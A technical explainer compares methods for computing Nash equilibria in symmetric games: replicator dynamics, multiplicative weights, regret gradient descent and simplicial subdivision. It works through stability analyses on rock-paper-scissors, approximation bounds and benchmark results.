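The centre of rock-paper-scissors is evolutionarily stable when w is above 1, as we saw with fictitious play, so it is also asymptotically stable under replicator dynamics if both players use the same mixture. If each player has a separate mixture, Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the equations preserve volume after a change of speed. A region of starting points then cannot shrink to a point in the interior, and only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. Replicator dynamics therefore does not converge to the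 centre in this case, even when w = 2.

### Spirals and circles in rock-paper-scissors

To see where the paths go, we can track the product x1x2x3. It is zero on the boundary of the triangle and reaches its maximum, 1/27, only at the centre. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, so the product grows at the rate

(u1 − ū) + (u2 − ū) + (u3 − ū) = (w − 1)(1 − 3(x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x1))

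The last factor is positive everywhere except at the centre, so the sign of w − 1 decides the outcome.

If w is above 1, the product rises and the path spirals in to the centre. If w = 1, the product is constant and the path is a closed loop. For example, the path from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) follows the curve where the product is 1/32, and the regret oscillates between about 0.13 and 0.27 forever.

If w is below 1, the product falls and the path spirals out towards the boundary, passing close to the rock, paper and scissors corners in turn. With w = 1/2, the regret eventually swings between about 0.22 near the edges and 0.5 near the corners, so no late stopping time gives a good approximate equilibrium.

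The continuous equation for a two-player game with three actions never has an isolated closed loop that attracts the paths around it. Such loops exist with four actions, and Hofbauer and Sigmund report that simulations also show chaos.

### How small the steps must be

The discrete update can fail where the continuous equation succeeds. Take w = 2 and a mixture at a small displacement y from the centre, so that x_a = 1/3 + y_a. The displacement changes the three payoffs by

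v = (−y2 + 2y3, 2y1 − y3, −y1 + 2y2)

and, to first order, one update replaces y by y + d v, where d = 1/(3c + 1). The entries of y sum to zero, so v has squared length 7|y|², and its product with y is −|y|²/2. The squared distance from the centre is therefore multiplied by

1 − d + 7d²

The term −d comes from the pull towards the centre. The term 7d² arises because each straight step along the curved path carries the mixture outwards. The factor is below 1 only if d is below 1/7, so c must exceed 2.

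| c | squared growth factor | distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1875 | doubles about every 8 steps |
| 2 | 1 | unchanged to first order |
| 4 | 163/169, about 0.964 | halves about every 38 steps |
| 100 | 0.9968 | halves about every 427 steps |

The smallest shift that rules out negative probabilities, c = 1, makes the method move away from the equilibrium. A very large c is safe but slow. Convergence is fastest at c = 13/3, so c = 4 is nearly optimal here, but we know this only because we already know the equilibrium.

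For other values of w above 1, the same calculation gives the condition c > w/(w − 1). The constant must exceed 11 for w = 1.1 and 101 for w = 1.01. For w = 1, no constant works. The average payoff is then zero and the three payoffs sum to zero, so each update multiplies x1x2x3 by

(u1 + c)(u2 + c)(u3 + c)/c³

The three factors in the numerator average c, so their product is less than c³ unless all three are equal. The product x1x2x3 therefore falls at every step, and the path spirals outward instead of following the closed loops of the continuous equation.

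Wiedenbeck and Brinkman point out that shifting and scaling the payoffs changes the effective step size. Halving all payoffs while keeping c fixed has the same effect as doubling c. Two users who run the same program on the same game can therefore get different results if they express the payoffs in different units. Even with a suitable direction of rotation, the update can settle into a closed loop, as Hofbauer and Sigmund show for a rock-paper-scissors game with unequal stakes and c = 13.

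### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights is a similar update from the theory of learning. It multiplies each probability by an exponential of its payoff and rescales:

x_a(t+1) = x_a(t) e^(η u_a(x)) / (sum over all actions b of x_b(t) e^(η u_b(x)))

The step size η replaces c, and adding a constant to all payoffs has no effect. If all actions start with equal probability, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(ηS), where S is its total past payoff. As η approaches zero, the rule approaches the replicator equation.

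A single decision-maker can use the rule without knowing how the payoffs arise. Sorin gives a short proof, for continuous time with η = 1, that the player's average shortfall against the best fixed action shrinks to zero whatever the opponents do. The integral of x_a's growth rate up to time T is the total by which action a has outperformed the player, and it equals ln(x_a(T)/x_a(0)). If all n actions start with equal probability, this total is at most ln n, so the average shortfall is at most (ln n)/T. Discrete steps add an error, but with η = 1/√T the average shortfall over T rounds shrinks like 1/√T.

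This guarantee compares payoffs over the whole history, so the current mixture can still be far from equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, η/3 replaces d near the centre. With w = 2, multiplicative weights converges there only if η is below 3/7, and with w = 1 it spirals outwards for every η.

An advantage of the exponential rule (multiplicative weights) is that it always eliminates strictly dominated actions, as the continuous equation does. An action is strictly dominated if some mixture earns more whatever the other players do. Under the update with the constant c, such an action can survive if no single action dominates it.

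### Why time averages behave like fictitious play

With w = 1, the continuous path never settles, but its time average converges to the centre. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009) explain this in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics* by linking the time average directly to fictitious play.

Let X(t) be the average of the mixture from time 0 to time t. In a symmetric two-player game, payoffs are linear, so the total payoff of action a up to time t is t u_a(X(t)). From an equal start, the current mixture is therefore proportional to

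e^(t u_a(X(t)))

This is the choice rule of smoothed fictitious play applied to the average X(t), with the smoothing τ equal to 1/t. As t grows, the current mixture comes ever closer to a best response to the average. The average moves according to

dX/dt = (x(t) − X(t))/t

which is the equation of continuous fictitious play, except that x(t) is only approximately a best response. An unequal start adds a fixed amount to each exponent, and its effect fades.

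The averages behave like the best response dynamics. In two-player zero-sum games, they converge to the set of equilibria. For w = 1 in a symmetric zero-sum game, the average payoff is always zero, so t u_a(X(t)) = ln(x_a(t)/x_a(0)). If all n strategies start with equal weight, the regret of X(t) is therefore at most (ln n)/t. In common-payoff games, the mixtures themselves converge.

For w = 1/2, the path stays longer near each successive corner, for the same reason that the runs of fictitious play lengthen. The share of scissors shrinks at rate 1 near the rock corner but recovers at only half that rate near the paper corner. Each stay is therefore about twice as long as the one before, and the path's average approaches the same Shapley triangle. The average has lower regret than the current mixture, but its regret does not go to zero.

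For w below 1, the general theorem allows the averages to approach either the centre or the triangle. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, proved directly that they approach the triangle. They found the same agreement in Shapley's game and Jordan's three-player game.

Jordan's game is a special case because each player's payoff depends on only one opponent. When payoffs are not linear, the average may not be an equilibrium. Hofbauer and colleagues cite a three-player game in which this happens for the average of a closed loop. For a symmetric game with many players, we therefore have to check the regret of the average separately.

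### Recent results on convergence

Giving extra weight to recent payoffs can turn circles into inward spirals. Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the latest payoffs twice, as optimistic fictitious play does. Near the centre of rock-paper-scissors with w = 1, one step of ordinary multiplicative weights multiplies the squared distance from the centre by 1 + η²/3, while the optimistic version multiplies it by about 1 − η²/3 for small η.

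*Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (2026) proves that in two-player zero-sum games, play approaches the set of fixed points from any starting strategies that use every action, provided the product of the two players' step sizes is small enough. If that set is finite, the mixed strategies converge to an equilibrium. According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), the rule converges exponentially when the equilibrium is unique, but convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and no single bound on the speed covers all games.

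*Convergence of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) studies a continuous version of this idea that adds a filtered copy of the payoffs to each action's running total. In the paper's rock-paper-scissors example, the newest payoffs count three times as much as very old ones, and the extra weight fades exponentially. With w = 1, paths that start near the centre then converge to it, whereas under the standard equation they circle it.

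Their theorem covers isolated interior equilibria of contractive games, in which actions that gain probability do not, on balance, gain payoff. Rock-paper-scissors is contractive if w is at least 1. The theorem also requires the filter to be strictly passive, a control theory condition that roughly means it always loses energy. Linearising the equations for w = 1/2 shows that the same filter also makes the centre attract nearby paths in this case, although the theorem does not cover it.

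At some other equilibria, no such filter can help. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) proved this in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* for interior equilibria where a small displacement in some direction grows without rotating. One example is the coin-flip equilibrium of the game that rewards matching choices, where an action becomes more attractive as it becomes more common. They can stabilise some mixture in every smooth game by letting old payoffs fade, but that mixture is only an approximate equilibrium. Reducing its regret bound requires less smoothing, which can make the mixture unstable again.

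Paths that do not converge may approach a cycle instead. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that the cycles that trap fictitious play in Shapley's and Jordan's games also attract replicator paths. According to *What preferences can* (2026), long-run behaviour is poorly understood outside zero-sum games and a few other classes.

*Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (Hirota, 2026) gives a test for two-player games in which each player has a separate mixed strategy. Using the payoffs and the starting strategies, the test can certify convergence to a chosen strict equilibrium without simulating the path. One player's strong lead for the target action can compensate for the other's weak position.

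Hirota's example adds a fourth action, coordination, to rock-paper-scissors. Two players who both coordinate earn 2 each, and a player who coordinates alone earns 0. Among the other three actions, a win earns 2, a tie 1 and a loss 0. If one player starts by coordinating with probability 1/10 and the other with probability 512/531, the second player's probability falls at first, but the test still proves that both players end up coordinating. The test cannot certify every successful start, and in random games its coverage shrinks quickly as the number of actions grows. A version for multiplicative weights requires small enough steps.

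In *On the tractability of Nash equilibrium*, Avramopoulos (2023) changes the replicator equation so that the payoffs come from a second mixture, determined at every moment by a pair of optimisation problems. He argues that, for any invertible payoff matrix with entries between 0 and 1, this second mixture is a symmetric equilibrium at every limit point of the path. The result is for continuous time and has no step-size rule or bound on the time needed, so it does not provide a polynomial-time algorithm for these games.

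## Gradient descent on the gain from deviating

Fictitious play and replicator dynamics both shift weight to actions that are doing well, and in some games this moves the mixture away from equilibrium. A more direct approach is to choose a function that is zero at every equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and change the mixture in a direction that lowers the function. This works on some games where those two methods fail, but it can stop at mixtures that are not equilibria.

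### Two kinds of gradient method

The term "gradient method" also covers a different procedure, in which all players adjust their own strategies to raise their own payoffs, treating the others' strategies as fixed. In a symmetric game, the gradient of a player's payoff with respect to that player's own probabilities is the list of deviation payoffs. If all players share a mixture that uses every action, the mixture therefore moves according to

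dx_a/dt = u_a(x) − m(x)

where m(x) is the plain average of the deviation payoffs, with every action counting equally.

In rock-paper-scissors, the distance r between the mixture and the centre then changes at the rate (1 − w)r/2. With w = 2 the path spirals in, and with w = 1 it circles the centre. With w = 1/2 the distance grows at the rate r/4, so the path moves away from the equilibrium, as it does under replicator dynamics. If the method takes discrete steps of size η with w = 1, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + 3η², so the path spirals outwards however small the steps are.

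Much of the research on such methods concerns games with continuous actions and usually seeks a local Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by slightly changing their own action. Li and colleagues warn against confusing this with a mixed-strategy equilibrium. If two players can choose any vectors and their payoffs are a product of the two, then both choosing the zero vector is a local Nash equilibrium. But the zero vector is not a probability distribution, so this equilibrium gives no information about the corresponding matrix game.

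### The sum of gains

Wiedenbeck and Brinkman use descent on a single function, which adds up the gains of all actions that earn more than the average:

G(x) = sum over all actions a of max(0, u_a(x) − ū(x))

G is the sum in the denominator of the Nash map. It is zero exactly when the regret is zero. With n actions, G lies between the regret and n − 1 times the regret, because there is always at least one action without a positive gain.

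To lower G, we need to know how it responds to each probability. Its derivative with respect to x_s is

sum over actions a with a positive gain of [∂u_a/∂x_s − u_s(x) − sum over all actions b of x_b ∂u_b/∂x_s]

The last two terms come from the average payoff, which changes both because action s gets more weight and because every action's payoff changes. The formula in Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's paper mistakenly applies the positive-gain condition to s instead of a, but their code is correct.

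Replicator dynamics needs only the n deviation payoffs at each step, while descent also needs their n² derivatives. In a two-player game, the derivatives are the entries of the payoff table. With more players, each deviation payoff is a sum over the possible combinations of opponents' actions. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman compute its derivative with respect to x_s by multiplying each term by c_s/x_s, where c_s is the number of opponents playing s in that combination, and adding up the results.

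A step against the gradient may produce negative entries or entries that don't sum to one, so the program replaces the result with the nearest point of the simplex. To find that point, it subtracts the same number from every entry and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the total is one. For example, it turns (0.7, 0.5, −0.1) into (0.6, 0.4, 0) by subtracting 0.1. A later step can raise an action's probability from zero, which is impossible under replicator dynamics.

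Adding a constant to all payoffs has no effect on this method, but doubling them doubles the gradient and therefore the length of each step.

### Reaching the centre of rock-paper-scissors

With w = 1/2, fictitious play ends up on the Shapley triangle and replicator dynamics spirals out towards the boundary. Descent on G goes to the equilibrium. To see why, let y be the displacement of the mixture from the centre. The gains of the three actions are, to first order,

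v = (−y2 + y3/2, y1/2 − y3, −y1 + y2/2)

so G is approximately the sum of the positive entries of v. A sum of this kind is convex, and it grows in proportion to the distance along any straight line from the centre. Its graph is a cone with six flat faces and its tip at the equilibrium. The cone is nearly round, with a height between 0.94 and 1.08 times the distance from the centre. On any face, a small step straight downhill brings the mixture closer to the tip.

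Further from the centre, the exact gains are smaller than these linear ones by |y|²/4, which bends the faces of the cone slightly. G still rises along every straight line from the centre to the boundary, so it has no other minimum, and descent with small enough steps can stop only at the centre.

The table shows three steps of size 0.1 from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

| step | rock | paper | scissors | regret |
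|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.156 |
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.308 | 0.258 | 0.121 |
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.290 | 0.338 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.292 | 0.353 | 0.355 | 0.050 |

The third step overshoots. A cone is as steep near its tip as elsewhere, so with a fixed step size the steps do not get shorter as the mixture approaches the equilibrium, and the mixture keeps jumping around the centre. The step size therefore has to shrink over time. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's code accepts either a fixed step size or a schedule.

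### A minimum that is not an equilibrium

Descent can fail on a game that every other method in this comparison solves easily. Three players each choose between two actions. Action 2 always pays 0. Action 1 pays 0.11 if neither opponent plays it, −0.19 if one does, and 0.51 if both do. If p is the probability of action 1, its deviation payoff is

u1 = 0.11(1 − p)² − 0.38p(1 − p) + 0.51p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.02

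This is at least 0.02 for every p, so action 1 is better than action 2 against every mixture, and the only symmetric equilibrium is p = 1. Fictitious play chooses action 1 in every round after the first. Replicator dynamics raises p steadily from any positive start. On Scarf's grid, the only fully labelled cell is the one next to p = 1.

Only action 1 ever has a positive gain, so G equals the regret:

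G(p) = (1 − p)((p − 0.3)² + 0.02)

Its derivative is −3p² + 3.2p − 0.71, which is zero at p ≈ 0.315 and p ≈ 0.752. The first is a local minimum with regret about 0.014, and the second is a local maximum with regret about 0.056. Descent from any p below 0.752 therefore ends near 0.315.

Raising p leaves fewer players on the worse action, which lowers the average gain from switching. Above p = 0.3 it also increases the advantage of action 1, which raises the average gain. Just above 0.315 the second effect is stronger, so G rises. Squaring the gains, a common way to smooth out the kinks in G, would not help, because the square of G has its minima in the same places.

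If we accept a regret of 0.05, the false minimum counts as an ε-equilibrium, although it is far from the true one. With ε = 0.01, we would discard it and try another start. A random p lies above 0.752 about a quarter of the time, so ten random starts have about a 94% chance of including at least one successful run.

False minima can also have a large regret. Suppose two players earn 0.9 for playing action 1 against itself, 0.4 for playing it against action 2, and nothing for playing action 2. If both play action 2, each could gain 0.4 by switching. But if both shift a small probability p to action 1, the regret rises to 0.4 + 0.1p − 0.5p². Replacing 0.9 and 0.4 with 1 and a number just below 0.5 produces a false minimum with a regret of almost half the payoff range.

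### Descent with a guarantee

In 2008 Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis turned regret descent into a method with a guaranteed result for every two-player game. Their method gives each player a separate strategy and minimises the larger of the two regrets. At each step, a linear program finds the pair of strategies towards which this maximum falls fastest. If no direction lowers it, the current pair is a stationary point. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the method comes close to a stationary point in polynomial time.

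As the last example shows, a stationary point can have a large regret, so the method has a second phase. The linear program also gives a best response for each player at the stationary point. In the example, both best responses are action 1, and together they form the exact equilibrium. In other games, the stationary point and the pair of best responses may both have a large regret, so the method also tries combinations of the two. The best of these candidates always has a regret of at most 0.3393, plus an arbitrarily small amount for numerical error.

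This remained the best guarantee until 2022. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) then lowered it to 1/3 by keeping the descent phase and adding a best response to an equal mix of the opponent's stationary strategy and best response. Later work showed that both bounds are tight, so a more careful analysis of the same algorithms cannot improve them.

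*A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) lowered the bound to about 0.3095, again without changing the descent phase. Its new step fixes one player's strategy and uses a linear program to find the strategy for the other player that minimizes the larger regret. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) reports that a later refinement lowers the bound to 0.30919.

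These algorithms may return different strategies for the two players even in a symmetric game. When both players must use the same mixture, the best guarantee comes from *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026), which does not use descent. The first part of its argument gives a guarantee of 1/3 in a few lines. For any mixture x, the highest payoff that an action earns against x, minus the lowest payoff that x earns against an action, is at least the regret of x. Linear programming can find the mixture that minimizes this difference. Let v be the minimum.

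The same linear program yields two mixtures a and b such that, for every action k, the payoff of a against k exceeds the payoff of k against b by at least v. Averaging over k with the probabilities of a, and then with those of b, gives

u(a, a) ≥ u(a, b) + v ≥ u(b, b) + 2v ≥ 2v

No payoff exceeds 1, so the regret of *a* is at most 1 − 2v. The regret of the first mixture is at most v, and one of these two bounds is always at most 1/3. Jaillet and Farina then improve *a* by repeatedly mixing in a little of another strategy, chosen to hold down the payoffs of the actions that do best against the current mixture. Thirteen of these steps guarantee a regret of at most 0.3, and more steps bring the bound arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293.

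With more players, the guarantees are much weaker. The standard technique adds one player at a time, each time turning a guaranteed regret of α into 1/(2 − α), which gives 1 − 1/k for k players. Tang and colleagues improve on this by alternating descent steps with repairs that reuse information from earlier repairs. For any fixed σ below about 1.587, they guarantee a regret of 1 − σ/k when k is large enough. This is still close to 1, the regret that any strategies would guarantee.

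This is probably unavoidable. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that End of the Line, the problem that defines PPAD, takes exponential time. They show that under this assumption, for every ε below 1, there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time method finds an ε-equilibrium in every game, even if the games are restricted to symmetric ones with payoffs of 0 or 1. These hard games have many actions, so the result does not conflict with the fast methods for many players and few actions.

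### When payoffs can only be sampled

In a large game, computing the deviation payoffs exactly may take too long, so we may have to estimate them from random rounds of play. At an equilibrium every true gain is zero or negative, but random errors make some of the estimated gains positive. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the positive errors and discards the negative ones, so the estimate of G is too high on average.

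Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*, designed a function that avoids this bias. It relies on the fact that a mixture using every action is an equilibrium exactly when all the deviation payoffs are equal. For a shared mixture, the simplest version is

L(x) = sum over all actions a of (u_a(x) − m(x))²

where m(x) is again the plain average. If we multiply two independent estimates of each difference instead of squaring one, the errors cancel on average. In rock-paper-scissors, L equals (1 + w + w²) times the squared distance from the centre, so it is a round bowl with its lowest point at the equilibrium for every w.

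Many equilibria leave some actions unused, and L may be large there. In the three-player game, L has its minimum at p = 0.3 and is never zero. Gemp and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for randomness to the payoffs, equal to τ times the entropy, as in smoothed fictitious play. This moves the equilibria slightly into the interior, where the adjusted payoffs are all equal. With τ = 0.01, the adjusted function for the three-player game is zero at a point extremely close to p = 1, but it still has a false minimum near p = 0.32.

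The lowest points of the adjusted function are good approximate equilibria, and Gemp and colleagues use global search methods to find them efficiently in a certain class of games. They also tried plain descent with sampled gradients, which did better than the best earlier methods in some large games but was slowed down by saddle points in others.

Multiplying two noisy estimates also produces a very noisy result. *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (2025) describes a successor to the earlier function, Nash Advantage Loss, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2025. It reduces the noise by using one random sample instead of two independent ones.

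### Games with a common payoff

If all players receive the same payoff, we can avoid false minima by using gradient ascent on that payoff instead of gradient descent on regret. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) proved in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* that if all players use the same mixture and it locally maximizes their common payoff, they are at a Nash equilibrium.

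Suppose k players all use the mixture x, and each moves a small probability t to action a. The chance that exactly one player's action changes is proportional to t, while the chance that several change is proportional to t² or less. To first order, the common payoff therefore changes by

k t (u_a(x) − ū(x))

If any action had a positive gain, this small shift would raise the payoff, so x could not be a local maximum. The two kinds of gradient method also coincide here, because gradient ascent on the common payoff moves the mixture in the same direction as each player's ascent on their own payoff. The mixture therefore cannot cycle.

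Emmons and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If each taxi serves the work group with probability p, the expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1.5 at p = 1/2. The taxis would earn 2 by agreeing to serve different groups, but neither can improve on 1.5 by changing its strategy alone.

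Gradient ascent on the common payoff does not find every symmetric equilibrium. If both groups are large and each needs both taxis, the taxis are playing the earlier game that rewards matching choices. Its coin-flip equilibrium has a payoff of 1/2, the lowest of any shared mixture, so ascent moves away from it towards p = 0 or p = 1. But descent on G reaches the coin flip from any p between 1/4 and 3/4, because G is zero at every equilibrium, regardless of its payoff.

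The theorem covers only changes by a single player. In the first taxi game, if one taxi goes to work slightly more often than half the time, the other strictly prefers to go home, and together they can move to separate roles. Emmons and colleagues show that in nondegenerate games, a local maximum among shared mixtures is still a local maximum under such joint changes only if no player randomises. In their random games with two to five players and two to five actions, joint changes could improve on the best shared mixture they found in 36% to 60% of cases.

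They searched for the best shared mixture with a standard local optimiser and with replicator dynamics, starting each from ten random mixtures. The two methods had nearly the same success rates. A single run found the best known solution 24% to 93% of the time, depending on the game, and the best of ten runs found it at least 87% of the time.

For two players and payoffs between 0 and 1, we can also bound the number of steps. If the regret is r, moving a fraction t of the way to a best response raises the common payoff by at least 2tr − 2t². With t = r/2, the increase is at least r²/2. The payoff cannot exceed 1, so the regret must fall to ε within 2/ε² steps, however many actions there are. For ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 steps. The procedure is fictitious play with a step length that depends on the regret instead of the number of rounds.

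The bound becomes very large at very high accuracy, reaching 2¹⁰¹ steps for ε = 2⁻⁵⁰. *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (Ghosh and Hollender, 2024) shows that finding a symmetric ε-equilibrium is CLS-complete when ε can be exponentially small, which is evidence that no method is fast in all cases. CLS contains the problems that lie both in PPAD and in a class for local search, and finding a point where gradient descent stops is one of its hardest problems. Researchers believe that CLS-complete problems are easier than PPAD-complete ones but still have no polynomial-time algorithm.

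The difficulty comes from requiring all players to use the same mixture. If they may act differently, the actions that give the largest entry in the payoff table form an exact equilibrium.

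## The methods compared on symmetric games

All four methods repeatedly calculate deviation payoffs at different mixtures, so the speed of that calculation limits the size of the games they can handle. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman made the calculation about ten thousand times faster, then ran replicator dynamics and gradient descent on games with up to 512 players.

### Storing a game with hundreds of players

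In a game with P players and A actions, one player's full payoff table has A^P entries. In a symmetric game, as we saw, it is enough to know how many opponents choose each action. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman call such a list of counts a configuration. They store one payoff per action for each configuration, which comes to

A × C(P + A − 2, P − 1)

payoffs, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

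| players | actions | one player's full table | payoffs stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 18 |
| 12 | 4 | 17 million | 1,456 |
| 512 | 4 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 90 million |
| 100 | 6 | 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ | 552 million |

The three-player number-naming game has six configurations of the two opponents' choices: 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 3. At the mixture (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), these have probabilities 0.01, 0.10, 0.08, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.16. A player who names 1 earns 0, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1 against them, for an expected payoff of 0.63, as before. The payoffs for naming 2 and 3 use the same six probabilities. The older approach lists the choices of all three players, including the player whose payoff we want, so it needs a separate set of probabilities for each action.

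The other improvements concern the arithmetic. The probability 0.10 is 2 × 0.1 × 0.5, where 2 is the number of orders in which the opponents can name 1 and 2. The program multiplies each stored payoff by its count once, before the search begins. With 33 players and five actions, some counts are too large for a 64-bit integer, so the program works with logarithms. It also runs on a graphics processor, which can handle many configurations and several mixtures at the same time.

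Graphics processors often use less precise numbers, so Wiedenbeck and Brinkman measured the rounding errors at 1,000 mixtures in each of their random test games. Even with hundreds of players, the errors were at least seven orders of magnitude smaller than the range of the payoffs.

### How long the searches take

In games with four actions, the new program calculates deviation payoffs for 384 players faster than the old approach does for 12, even though it goes through 9.5 million configurations and the old approach goes through only 455 combinations of actions. Replicator dynamics ran about 10,000 times faster than in the previous implementation.

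For these timings, Wiedenbeck and Brinkman ran replicator dynamics and gradient descent from 100 starting mixtures for 1,000 steps each, in games with four, six and eight actions. They reached 512 players only with four actions, because with six or eight the stored game hit their memory limit of one gibibyte with far fewer players. Gradient descent consistently took about ten times as long as replicator dynamics, because it also needs a derivative for every pair of actions.

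They describe both methods as "many orders of magnitude faster" than complete methods such as simplicial subdivision, but give no timing for any complete method. A rough count of the work doesn't settle whether the difference is that large. For a game with 100 players, three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the earlier bounds require a grid with d = 19,900 to guarantee a regret of at most 0.01. A direct walk across that grid visits about 25,000 cells and calculates the deviation payoffs at one new point in each. A hundred runs of replicator dynamics with 1,000 steps each need 100,000 such calculations. With eight actions, the direct walk visits about 750,000 cells, so it needs about 7.5 times as many calculations as the hundred runs.

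The real difference could be much larger. The walk may take long detours, which grow exponentially in the worst case. A graphics processor can also advance many replicator runs together, while a single walk must evaluate its points one at a time because each label determines the next point. But most of the ten-thousand-fold speedup would also benefit Scarf's method, since it uses the same deviation payoffs.

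### Which equilibria the searches find

Wiedenbeck and Brinkman show the results for three games with three actions each. In the first, with 100 players, replicator dynamics and gradient descent found the same three equilibria. Replicator dynamics found two more, and gradient descent found another six. In the second game, replicator dynamics found four equilibria and gradient descent found two, although several of its runs stopped close to the two it missed and might have reached them with better step sizes. In the third, gradient descent found ten and replicator dynamics found three.

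These games show how the methods differ, but not how often each succeeds. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman generated them from random smooth functions, such as sines and bell curves, and give no success rates over a larger sample. They do report a general pattern in the third game, where more of the descent runs failed, but replicator paths went to certain equilibria so often that they missed others entirely.

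Suppose two players each choose one of three actions, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The game has seven symmetric equilibria, one for each nonempty set of actions, in which both players choose among those actions with equal probability. From almost any interior start, replicator dynamics converges to the pure equilibrium for whichever action was most common at first, so it finds only three of the seven. G is zero at all seven, and descent with small enough steps stays near any of them if it starts close enough, so it can find them all with enough starting points.

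Fictitious play did poorly, and Wiedenbeck and Brinkman call it and other methods based on best responses "ineffective on large symmetric games". In their plot of a typical run, it follows a similar path to repeated application of the Nash map. Fictitious play moves in straight lines towards the corners, while the Nash map can follow a curve because it increases the weight on several actions at once. Neither converged reliably to equilibria in which players randomise.

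Some of these failures may be due to slow convergence rather than cycling. In rock-paper-scissors with w = 1, the regret of fictitious play after t rounds is about 2/(3√t), so it takes roughly 440,000 rounds to fall below 0.001. By default, gameanalysis, an open-source Python library that includes many of these methods, stops fictitious play after 10,000 rounds and rejects any mixture whose regret is 0.001 or more. It would reject this run even though the run is converging.

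### Independent tests of simplicial subdivision

Other researchers have timed simplicial subdivision, but on games where each player has a separate strategy. *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* (Porter, Nudelman and Shoham, 2005) compares it with a search through supports that starts with the smallest. Among supports of the same total size, the search first tries those in which all players use similar numbers of actions.

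Before solving any equations for a support, the program looks for an action in it that always earns less than another action when the opponents stay within their supports. No equilibrium with those supports can use such an action. In rock-paper-scissors, this rules out six of the seven possible supports for a shared mixture. If everyone plays only rock, paper earns more than rock. If everyone plays only rock and paper, paper earns more than rock against either action. The same reasoning rules out the other single actions and pairs, so the program only has to solve the support with all three actions.

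Porter and colleagues tested six-player, five-action games from 22 classes and stopped each run after 30 minutes. Support search had a lower median time than simplicial subdivision in every class, but it led less consistently in the share of games solved and in the average time for solved games. They then tested larger games with independent random payoffs. With six players and seven or eight actions, simplicial subdivision and the global Newton method solved none of the games in time, while support search still solved most.

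The test games favour support search because many of them have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and support search checks for these first. Porter and colleagues argue that adding the same check to the other methods would help but would not close the gap. All the methods did worse as the players' interests became more opposed, although the global Newton method was only slightly affected. Simplicial subdivision began to slow when the correlation between players' payoffs fell to about 0.4. Support search slowed much more abruptly, but only when the correlation was between 0 and −0.1.

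Support search is also less dependable than these results suggest. Li and colleagues' support-enumeration program was fast on random two-player games with ten actions per player but timed out in all their other tests, which included games with 100 and 1,000 actions. Support search may do badly when every equilibrium uses many actions.

In a symmetric game, the search for an equilibrium is much smaller if all players must use the same mixture. With six players and five actions each, there are about 890 million combinations of supports when players can use different mixtures, but only 31 possible supports when they share one.

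Simplicial subdivision looks much better on small games. Berg and Sandholm (2017), in *Exclusion Method for Finding Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Games*, ran Gambit's programs on nine classes of games with three players and three actions, and required a regret of at most 0.001. The table shows four of the classes. Gambit's function minimiser, like gradient descent, searches for the lowest point of a function that is zero at every equilibrium.

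| class of games | simplicial subdivision, average time | simplicial subdivision, unsolved | function minimiser, unsolved | exclusion method, average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collaboration | 0.05 s | none | 99% | 2.8 s |
| polymatrix | 0.07 s | 0.3% | 92% | 172 s |
| negatively correlated payoffs | 0.67 s | 2.8% | 100% | 95 s |
| random graphical | 0.17 s | 3% | 99% | 35,000 s |

The descent method, a function minimiser, took between 0.2 and 0.35 seconds on average, so simplicial subdivision was usually faster here as well as far more reliable. Descent might do better from 100 starting points, or on a single shared mixture, but these results count against the idea that simplicial subdivision is always slower.

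In theory, simplicial subdivision should solve every game. Berg and Sandholm counted a run as a failure if the program got stuck, returned nothing or missed the required accuracy. They switched to a newer version of Gambit for this method because the older one had a bug. The failures may therefore be due more to the software than to the algorithm.

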